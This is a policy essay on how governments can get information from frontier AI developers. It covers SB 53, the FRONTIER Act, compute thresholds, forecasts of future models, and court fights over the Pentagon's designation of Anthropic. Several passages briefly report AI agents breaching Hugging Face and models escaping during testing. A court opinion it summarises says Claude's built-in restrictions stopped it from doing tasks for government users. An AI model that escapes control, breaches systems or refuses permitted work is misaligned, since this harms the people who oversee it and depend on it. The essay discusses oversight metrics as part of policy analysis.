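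The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and if it doesn't pass before a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also released a draft of a wider bill, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced that draft by early December.

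Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill on September 24, 2026. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Giving the agency this job would remove the doubt about whether questions on AI safety fit its consumer protection role.

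John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger proposal. Their draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Neither Senate proposal has become law, and either would face the same January deadline as the House bill.

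If Congress passed one of the bills that override state law, and its reporting duties were weak, officials could end up knowing less than they do under SB 53.

### Compute, revenue, spending or ability

Each of these laws and bills has to identify dangerous models by some feature that a company can measure. Computation appealed to lawmakers because it is known in advance and because, for years, larger training runs produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made this case and added that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

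Until recently, the main worry was that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect this worry, since officials would review its thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them.

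In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence of the opposite problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, the total includes reinforcement learning, so it covers the main kinds of computation that SB 53 counts.

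This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. "Most" leaves room for its largest models to exceed the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties apply to each frontier model separately. If a Claude model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment when releasing it or to report an incident involving it. The law only encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models. So a threshold meant to identify the most capable models of 2026 missed some of them, which is a serious failure for a rule meant to inform the state about the frontier.

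Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish accepts that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. An argument against a company's apparent interest deserves some weight, but the lower threshold would also cover competitors' smaller models, so the proposal is not entirely against Anthropic's interest.

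A lower threshold would cover many more models, because the cluster of 10,000 chips that needs about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations needs about 12 to reach 10^25. But the number of models matters less than the number of companies. If a law keeps its revenue test, most of the additional models will belong to developers that already have staff to write the reports. California would have to be more careful with its basic duties, which apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

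Revenue has a different weakness. It shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose Larkfield has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and earned $200 million, nearly all of it last year. It would not count as a large developer under California law, so it would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of internal-use risk. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to do both. But if it had used its models only internally and earned just $40 million, it would fall outside the bill's large tier too, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that uses its best models only for its own research may worry officials more than one that sells them, so Congress would do better to drop the revenue condition for companies that spend this much.

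Lawmakers mainly care about what a model can do. But if a law applied only to models with certain abilities, the developer would usually run the tests that decided whether it applied, and could avoid a duty by testing badly.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as a partial substitute. It measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it tracks progress that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a law that used loss alone could miss a large gain in dangerous ability.

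A compute threshold of about 10^25, combined with a spending test, seems the best available way to decide which companies must report. How much detail they owe on each model could then depend on its tested abilities. These rules would still miss some risks. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no logs of its use on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, which would not depend on what the developer knows.

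### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has done little so far to make incidents public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, observes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Officials may have received confidential reports, and the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Still, the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, which was the sort of event legislators had in mind when they listed hacking and loss of control among their concerns.

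*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a fairly hopeful view of SB 53, describing it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, the report still lists basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also says California should build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report is informed by close knowledge of the law but is not fully detached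 from it.

Checking compliance is the weaker part of the arrangement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

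AEI defends the approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but not to stop officials from asking follow-up questions, because a power to ask does not become outdated when the technology changes.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to demand information from AI developers. If Larkfield states in its quarterly summary that its internal model poses a low risk of catastrophe, the office cannot use SB 53 to demand the test results supporting that claim, or to ask why Larkfield left out a particular test. It also cannot require an account of a model's escape that hurt nobody, or any report on a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's attorney general can subpoena a company, as happened to OpenAI that autumn, but an investigation of possible lawbreaking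 is a cumbersome way to clarify a routine report.

State officials have acknowledged several of these gaps. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, transparency about automated AI research, and independent testing throughout training, development and release. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

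On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill, subject to technical corrections, and expects it to pass in a similar form. But California may not be able to enforce it if Congress first overrides state laws on AI model development.

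## Asking about models that have not been built

SB 53 and similar laws deal almost entirely with models that a company has already trained. An official who wants warning of the next model has to ask about the future, and some requests demand much more than others. The mildest is to ask when a training run will start. A government can also require notice once a developer knows that a model will cross a legal threshold, or demand the forecasts that a company has already made of its models' abilities. The most intrusive request is for a forecast that the company would not otherwise have made.

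### Scheduled training runs

A large training run leaves evidence before it starts, because someone has to reserve chips, electricity and staff. The quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 relied on this. Each filing would have covered any run above 10^26 operations that a company planned for the next six months.

Under the text in the Federal Register, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training, counted as two operations.

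Suppose Larkfield's next run needs 2 × 10^26 operations, and its cluster can in theory perform 10^20 a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the cluster achieves 40 percent of its maximum. The run then takes

2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

Filings are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so how much warning officials get depends on when Larkfield decides to train the model and when training starts relative to those dates.

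| Larkfield decides | Run starts | First filing that includes it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March | October 14 | April 15 | 182 days |
| In March | October 20 | July 15 | 97 days |
| August 1 | October 10 | October 15 | None, as the run began 5 days earlier |
| July 16 | August 1 | October 15 | None, as the run ended 17 days earlier |

Larkfield obeys the rule in every case. In the first two cases, moving the start date by six days nearly halves the warning, and in the last two, officials learn of the run too late to prepare. If the department sent its follow-up questions about the October 10 run on November 1, the answers would be due on December 1, six days before the run finished. Faster hardware makes the problem worse, because a cluster ten times as fast would finish the same run in under six days. The department could have mostly fixed this by requiring notice within two weeks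 of the decision, and always before the run began.

It would also have had to define a plan, because the reporting duty applies to what a company "plans" and the proposal leaves that word undefined. In *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), the law firm Winston & Strawn warned that the proposal borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from export controls, which covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. That might have obliged companies to report runs they merely thought likely. But the word "knowledge" appears only in the proposal's list of definitions, not in the duty to report.

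Larkfield's executives still disagree about its spring run, so a lawyer could reasonably advise the company either to report it or to leave it out. Winston & Strawn note that under the department's existing survey rules, willfully failing to answer can bring up to a year in prison. Companies would therefore have had good reason to want a definition.

### Notice that a model will cross a threshold

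The EU's AI Act requires providers to give notice after a specific event instead of on fixed dates. The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that it will.

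Larkfield's cluster would pass 10^25 operations on the third day of its run. If the company approved the run on August 1 and reserved the chips, it would already know this, so its notice would be due by August 15, eight weeks before the run began on October 10. The American rule would not have required a report until October 15.

The phrase "becomes known" leaves some room for delay. A company whose executives were still arguing about the run might claim not to know until the model had crossed the threshold, and its notice could then arrive in the last week of October. That claim would be hard to sustain because, according to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends.

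Article 52 requires the developer to predict only how much computation it will use, not what the model will be able to do. Legislators had already decided that training with computation above a set threshold probably produces a powerful model. A developer that disagrees may argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Before training, that argument would be a forecast of the model's abilities, but the developer would be making it by choice.

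### Forecasts of what a model will be able to do

Developers already forecast their models' abilities for their own purposes. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. The threshold is met when the company sees or expects abilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic said in the registration statement for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

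An official who asks for such an estimate and the reasoning behind it gives the company little extra work. The estimate may still be out of date. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that published its own investigation of Anthropic in the same week. After reading the investigation, she thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

The EU asks for more than existing estimates. Independent experts, with chairs including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory's safety framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" that they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. Companies that choose to sign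 must therefore make this forecast for the government, even if they have never made one before.

Its drafters took some care to make the question answerable. For each major risk, the developer first defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then estimates when one of its models will reach that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and must use its best efforts to collect relevant evidence from models already on the market.

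Suppose Larkfield puts a model in its second tier for hacking if it helps a skilled attacker, and in its third if it finds unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Its best model is in the second tier. Larkfield could write that it expects to reach the third between April and November 2027, with a 20 percent chance of a later date, assuming the spring training run goes ahead. An official can check this forecast against events more easily than a statement that future models will be "significantly more capable", which could hardly turn out false. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, covers estimates like these as well as ordinary matters such as testing methods.

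A second request in the Code comes closer to asking developers to describe their future models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that includes a "high-level description" of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including its use of other AI systems. The report must also describe how more advanced models may differ in abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards the signatory intends to add. The Code says the office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change".

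Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well any of this works. The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the developer confirming it, but the public may see much less. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code. Only the office can compare confidential estimates with what happened later, and it will need a record of old estimates to do so.

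### How accurate the forecasts are likely to be

The main reason to ask for forecasts is to gain warning time. With three months' notice that a model will probably be much better at hacking, a government could prepare tests, hire evaluators and press hospitals and banks to fix old software. That warning time may shrink. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, abilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI says progress could also slow down, which an official would want to know too.

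The other reason is that developers know things that outside forecasters mostly have to guess. Larkfield's researchers know how small trial models have performed, how much data and computation the next model will get, and which new training methods seem to work. They also learn the model's pretraining loss, which helps predict its later strength, as soon as it can be measured.

A developer with that knowledge may still not answer candidly. It has a reason to predict slow progress to a regulator that might restrict its next model, and fast progress when it is raising money. Its public forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell officials in confidence.

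Even candid forecasts can be wrong, though some have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error makes the overall record less reassuring, because hacking is one of the abilities governments most want warning of.

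Giving a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem either, because people choose ranges that are too narrow. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question. The Code of Practice partly allows for this by requiring signatories to set safety margins that take uncertainties into account, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. An agency could easily ask for the same thing by requiring a developer to attach its last four estimates to each new one.

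A company's forecast can also depend on its rivals, whose plans it knows no better than anyone else does. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a July 2026 meeting, signatories of the Code and the AI Office discussed clauses that let a developer consider going ahead with more capable models if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The office said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A developer with such a clause cannot say exactly when it will build a dangerous model, because the timing depends partly on what its competitors release.

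### What a forecast can cost the company

Even a list of training runs is commercially valuable. A rival that learned the date and size of Larkfield's next run could estimate when the model would come out and how strong it might be, then release its own model sooner. If the rival also had a forecast of the model's abilities, it would know which products to worry about. If Larkfield's shares were publicly traded, the document could also move their price, so every official with a copy would hold inside information.

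A company's legal liability for a forecast depends on what happens later. If Larkfield's spring model turns out to find software flaws unaided, and the company had estimated a 5 percent chance of this, a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that it dismissed the danger, even though things with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty. If the estimate had been 60 percent, the lawyer could argue that the company knew about the danger and went ahead. Even if the First Amendment protects the forecast as opinion, a plaintiff could still use it as evidence of what the company knew.

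These fears could change what people write down. If a law covers only forecasts that already exist, Larkfield's lawyers can reduce the company's exposure by telling researchers to discuss expectations in meetings but not write them down. The government would then learn nothing, and the company would plan its safeguards less carefully. Requiring every developer to produce an estimate removes this incentive. In that respect the Code's approach, although more intrusive, may do less damage than a demand for existing documents.

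Companies still have a reason to give vague estimates. Larkfield could estimate that it will reach the third tier between 2027 and 2035 and be almost certain to be right. The Code's requirement to justify the estimate helps a little, because an official can ask which assumption allows for 2035. Protecting companies from punishment for honest mistakes would help more, because they would have less reason to avoid narrow estimates.

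### New chemicals and known trends

American chemical law requires companies to give the government information about products they have not yet made. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes. The notice covers the chemical's identity and structure, its intended uses, how much the company expects to make, and how many workers it will expose. The company must submit the safety data it has and describe other data that it knows about or can reasonably find. It doesn't generally have to run new toxicity tests before filing.

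An AI law could borrow two features of this statute. First, it requires notice a set time before the event, so a company cannot start unreported between two filings. If Larkfield had to give 90 days' notice and decided on August 1 to train a model, it could not begin before October 30. Second, companies must provide information they have or can reasonably obtain, which they can do truthfully even if they don't know how toxic the chemical will be.

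Officials could not use a notice about a planned AI model the way the EPA uses a notice about a new chemical. A chemical's structure is known before anyone manufactures it in bulk, and EPA scientists can predict some of its hazards from similar molecules. Nobody can predict a planned AI model's abilities as reliably from its budget, design or data. Chemical law also exempts small quantities made for research and development, on the assumption that the laboratory stage is relatively safe. The summer's AI escapes happened during testing, so a research exemption would exclude the models that most worry officials. The 90 days also serve as a waiting period, because the EPA must review a new chemical and can restrict it before production starts. Copying that arrangement for AI would turn a request for information into something close to a license.

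Securities law is a better model for handling uncertain statements. A publicly traded company must tell investors about known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. If a large customer has said it will leave next year, the company cannot wait for the revenue to disappear before disclosing this. Under 1989 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies must disclose the likely effects of what they already know, but may choose whether to predict future trends or less predictable effects of known ones.

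The same distinction would be useful for AI. Suppose three successive Larkfield models scored 20, 45 and 70 percent on the company's own test of unaided hacking. An agency could fairly require Larkfield to report this known trend and say whether it expects the trend to continue. Larkfield could only guess whether its next model will invent a kind of attack that nobody has tested for, and an agency would gain much less by demanding that guess.

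In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress encouraged companies to make voluntary forecasts by protecting them from some private lawsuits. Investors generally cannot win a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove the company actually knew the statement was false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's statement about imminently meeting its threshold.

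*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws on securities law for AI disclosures more generally, including how the SEC handles cybersecurity incidents and decides what is material. The approach seems weakest for safety because materiality depends on what matters to a reasonable investor. A small chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen may matter enormously to the public while barely changing the value of the developer's shares. Companies without public investors usually file no disclosures.

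The safe harbor would also need rewriting. It limits private suits but leaves the SEC free to bring its own cases, which is tolerable because the SEC does not decide whether a company may sell its next product. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, so a developer may be most afraid of the official who reads its forecast. Congress could forbid penalties for honest estimates that turn out wrong, but it could hardly tell the Secretary to ignore a credible estimate of disaster. Developers will therefore still have some reason to understate dangers, and officials should keep that in mind when they read low estimates.

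### Measuring the research instead

An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for current measurements that tend to change before a model's abilities do. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would report how much of their own research AI systems were doing.

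ARI based the timetable on securities filings. A developer would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that went to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research. Figures a company has to estimate, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement them.

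Each filing would also report what share of the AI's output a person examined, whether supervisors could intervene before the company used the results, and whether the work came too fast for anyone to assess properly. Suppose that from one quarter to the next, the share of Larkfield's research computing used by its AI agents rose from 20 percent to 45 percent, while the share of their work that people checked fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. An official would have good reason to expect the next model sooner and to ask who was overseeing the agents, but would not know what that model could do.

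Because the filings describe the company's research as a whole, one large model would bring all of it within the rules. The 10^26 threshold is therefore less of a weakness here than in SB 53, whose duties apply to each frontier model separately. ARI would protect companies that corrected their own errors in good faith. It would penalize knowingly false statements, but no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. These terms suit measurements because a company has far less excuse for misreporting its computing records than for misjudging the future. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a similar ARI framework in October, while President Trump's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

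Anthropic has shown that a developer can produce figures of this kind. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to 吕 (2026), in the Chinese business news report *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that a person set a high-level goal and Claude did most of the work from start to finish, while people supervised and checked the work and made the final decisions. About 30,000 agents were running inside the company at any one time.

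A regulator would want warning of a change like the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and Anthropic gave it without having to predict anything. Such figures also depend heavily on definitions. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, but the share was about 12 percent when counting only research driven by AI. A company free to choose would probably report the higher figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between AI helping with a task and leading it is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require common methods and outside checks. An agency would have to settle such definitions before the first filing, or the numbers would be of little use for comparison.

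Leading indicators of how research is changing also give only a rough idea of what it will produce. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, progress that used to take a year would take about nine months, and at the high end about four. METR had unusually deep access to the company, so a regulator reading quarterly filings should not expect a more precise estimate. Officials can use the measurements to decide when to look more closely, for instance by testing the newest internal model, but not as a substitute for testing.

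### Rewriting the question

"Describe your future models" is a bad question because Larkfield cannot tell which models it means, how certain a plan has to be, or what would make an answer false. A careful company will send several pages that commit it to nothing. An agency with the necessary authority could ask this instead:

> 1. List every training run that you expect to exceed 10^25 operations and that, as of December 1, 2026, you have approved, reserved computing power for, or described to investors as planned. For each, give the expected start date and number of operations, and say what remains undecided.
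> 2. For each level of dangerous ability in your safety framework that none of your models has reached, attach your latest written estimate of when one will, along with any earlier estimates. If you have none, give a range of dates with your main assumptions, or explain why you cannot.
> 3. For the last two quarters, give the share of your research computing that AI systems used for autonomous work, and the share of that work's output that a person reviewed.
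> 4. If you approve another run of this size or change an answer substantially, tell us within 14 days and before the run starts.

The 10^25 threshold would cover many powerful models that a 10^26 threshold would miss. Larkfield's chief executive has already announced the spring run, so the mention of investors settles the argument about it. Larkfield can list the run and add that the budget covers only half the cost and that the head of research wants to wait, since all of this, including the disagreement, is present fact.

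The second item is the only one that may require a new forecast, and it lets a company decline if it explains why. Some developers will abuse that option, but without it a company with no basis for an estimate would have to invent one, and officials could not tell the invented estimate from a serious forecast. The agency should state in the request that it will not treat an honest estimate as false merely because events turn out differently. The agency can promise this only for its own enforcement, so protecting companies from private suits would require a statute.

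Suppose Larkfield answers that it will probably reach the third hacking tier between April and November 2027, assuming that the spring run starts in March and uses known training methods. In February, its researchers discover a much better method, and an internal model reaches the tier within weeks. The forecast was wrong, but the answer was true when Larkfield gave it. Officials can see from the stated assumption what changed, and the fourth item requires Larkfield to report the change to them within 14 days.

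## Deciding what counts as a national security concern

The quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have let officials ask AI developers about specific subjects, such as training runs, model weights and red-team results. Its list of subjects ended with a catch-all clause for "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The proposal did not define that phrase, so the clause could have covered almost anything.

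The department had good reason to leave room for dangers it had not thought of. California's fixed list of reportable incidents did not cover the Hugging Face breach. But an open category gives considerable power to whoever interprets it. In 2026 the federal government twice took severe measures against Anthropic on national security grounds that the company disputed.

### What the catch-all clause could cover

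The clause does not specify whose activities it means, how likely or serious a risk must be, or who has to be concerned about it. California's SB 53, by comparison, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than a set number of casualties or amount of damage.

Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Read this way, the clause would let officials ask only for further facts about what a model can do and how well the company protects it. Under a broader reading, they could ask about anything they connected with national security, including a developer's customers and contracts.

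The department relied on the Defense Production Act, so each question would also have needed a link to "national defense" as the Act defines it. Here is how six possible questions to Larkfield might fare:

| Question | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Link to national defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can your internal model help someone design a pathogen? | Covered | Covered | Homeland security |
| Has anyone tried to steal your weights? | Covered | Covered | Homeland security |
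| Which foreign nationals can copy the weights? | Probably covered | Covered | Homeland security |
| Which foreign companies are your largest customers? | Not covered | Covered | Weak |
| How many office jobs could your spring model replace? | Not covered | Covered | Weak, through economic security |
| Why did you refuse the Army's contract terms? | Not covered | Covered | Military production |

The Act's definition is broader than one might expect. It includes protecting critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, which under the Act includes economic security and public health. An official could therefore try to justify even the question about office jobs, although the link is remote. The question about the Army fits the definition more easily, even though it has nothing to do with whether the model is safe, because the definition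 restricts the subject of a question but does not require the question to be about a danger.

A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, because the wide one would leave little reason to list the other subjects. That would have been of limited help to Larkfield, because it would have had 30 days to answer and a ruling could have taken much longer.

### How far courts defer to security judgments

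A company that challenged such a question would soon encounter *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some earlier charges, and a drinking problem. His job required a clearance, so the Navy fired him. Egan appealed to the board that reviews firings of federal employees.

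The Supreme Court held that the board could not reconsider whether Egan deserved a clearance. The board could check whether his job required one, whether the Navy had denied it, and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. The justices reasoned that predicting whether someone might compromise secrets takes expertise that an outside board lacks. They added that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs unless Congress provided otherwise.

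Government lawyers cite *Egan* in many disputes unrelated to security clearances. Its reasoning suits predictions, such as whether terrorists could use a certain model to make a weapon, much better than it suits the interpretation of statutes, which *Loper Bright* leaves to judges. A court would probably accept an agency's view that AI help with pathogens is dangerous, but decide for itself whether "national defense" includes office jobs.

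The facts also differ because Egan wanted access to the government's secrets, which nobody has a right to, while an official who questions Larkfield wants access to the company's.

### Fair notice and vagueness

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they must do. In the leading recent case, performers swore during live award shows that Fox broadcast in 2002 and 2003, and an ABC police drama briefly showed an actress's bare buttocks. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, announced that even a single expletive could count as indecent. It then found that both networks had broken the rules, although the broadcasts came before the new policy, and fined ABC stations about $1.24 million.

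In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set these decisions aside without dissent because the FCC had not given the networks fair notice. The justices explained that clear rules tell people what the law requires and keep officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. They did not decide whether the new indecency policy was constitutional.

A developer could use *Fox* most easily against a duty to volunteer information. If a law required Larkfield to report any activity that presents a national security concern, and officials later fined it for leaving out a conversation with a foreign investor, the company could fairly object that it had no way of knowing the conversation counted. Under the 2024 proposal, the department would instead have sent specific questions, and a question about foreign customers is clear even if the department has no authority to ask it.

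Enforcement could still be arbitrary. Under the catch-all clause, an official could question one developer about its customers and contracts without questioning its rivals, and would not have to cite a rule for treating them differently.

### Seeing and answering the evidence

*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) limits what the government can do in secret after it has identified a threat. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training. The committee, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The government did not show Ralls the evidence behind either order.

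The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Even in a national security case, the company was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not review whether the President was right about the danger.

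This protection applies when the government takes something away. A developer that is asked a question has not yet lost property or legal standing. Larkfield therefore could not use *Ralls* to demand the intelligence that led an official to ask about its weights. It would have a much stronger claim if officials used its answer to block a model.

### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested several of these principles on Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 it told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

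According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that he would designate it a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

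Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon made the designation under two statutes that allow it to exclude risky technology suppliers. The statutes define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each one in a different court. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
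| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Open-ended wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Covers openly stated contract terms? | No | Yes |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
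| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands |

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, though the Pentagon tests every version before using it. The day after the designation, the same official told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

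Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on security, but held that even maximum deference could not help the government when officials had no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. On due process, she relied on *Ralls* and on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. That case concerned Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that, unless there was a specific need for urgency, the government must first notify a company, disclose its unclassified material and let the company respond in writing. Lin saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently.

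A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

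Lin had considered similar evidence and given it much less weight. In the episode she described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive asked a question, and chief executive Dario Amodei confirmed that the company did not object.

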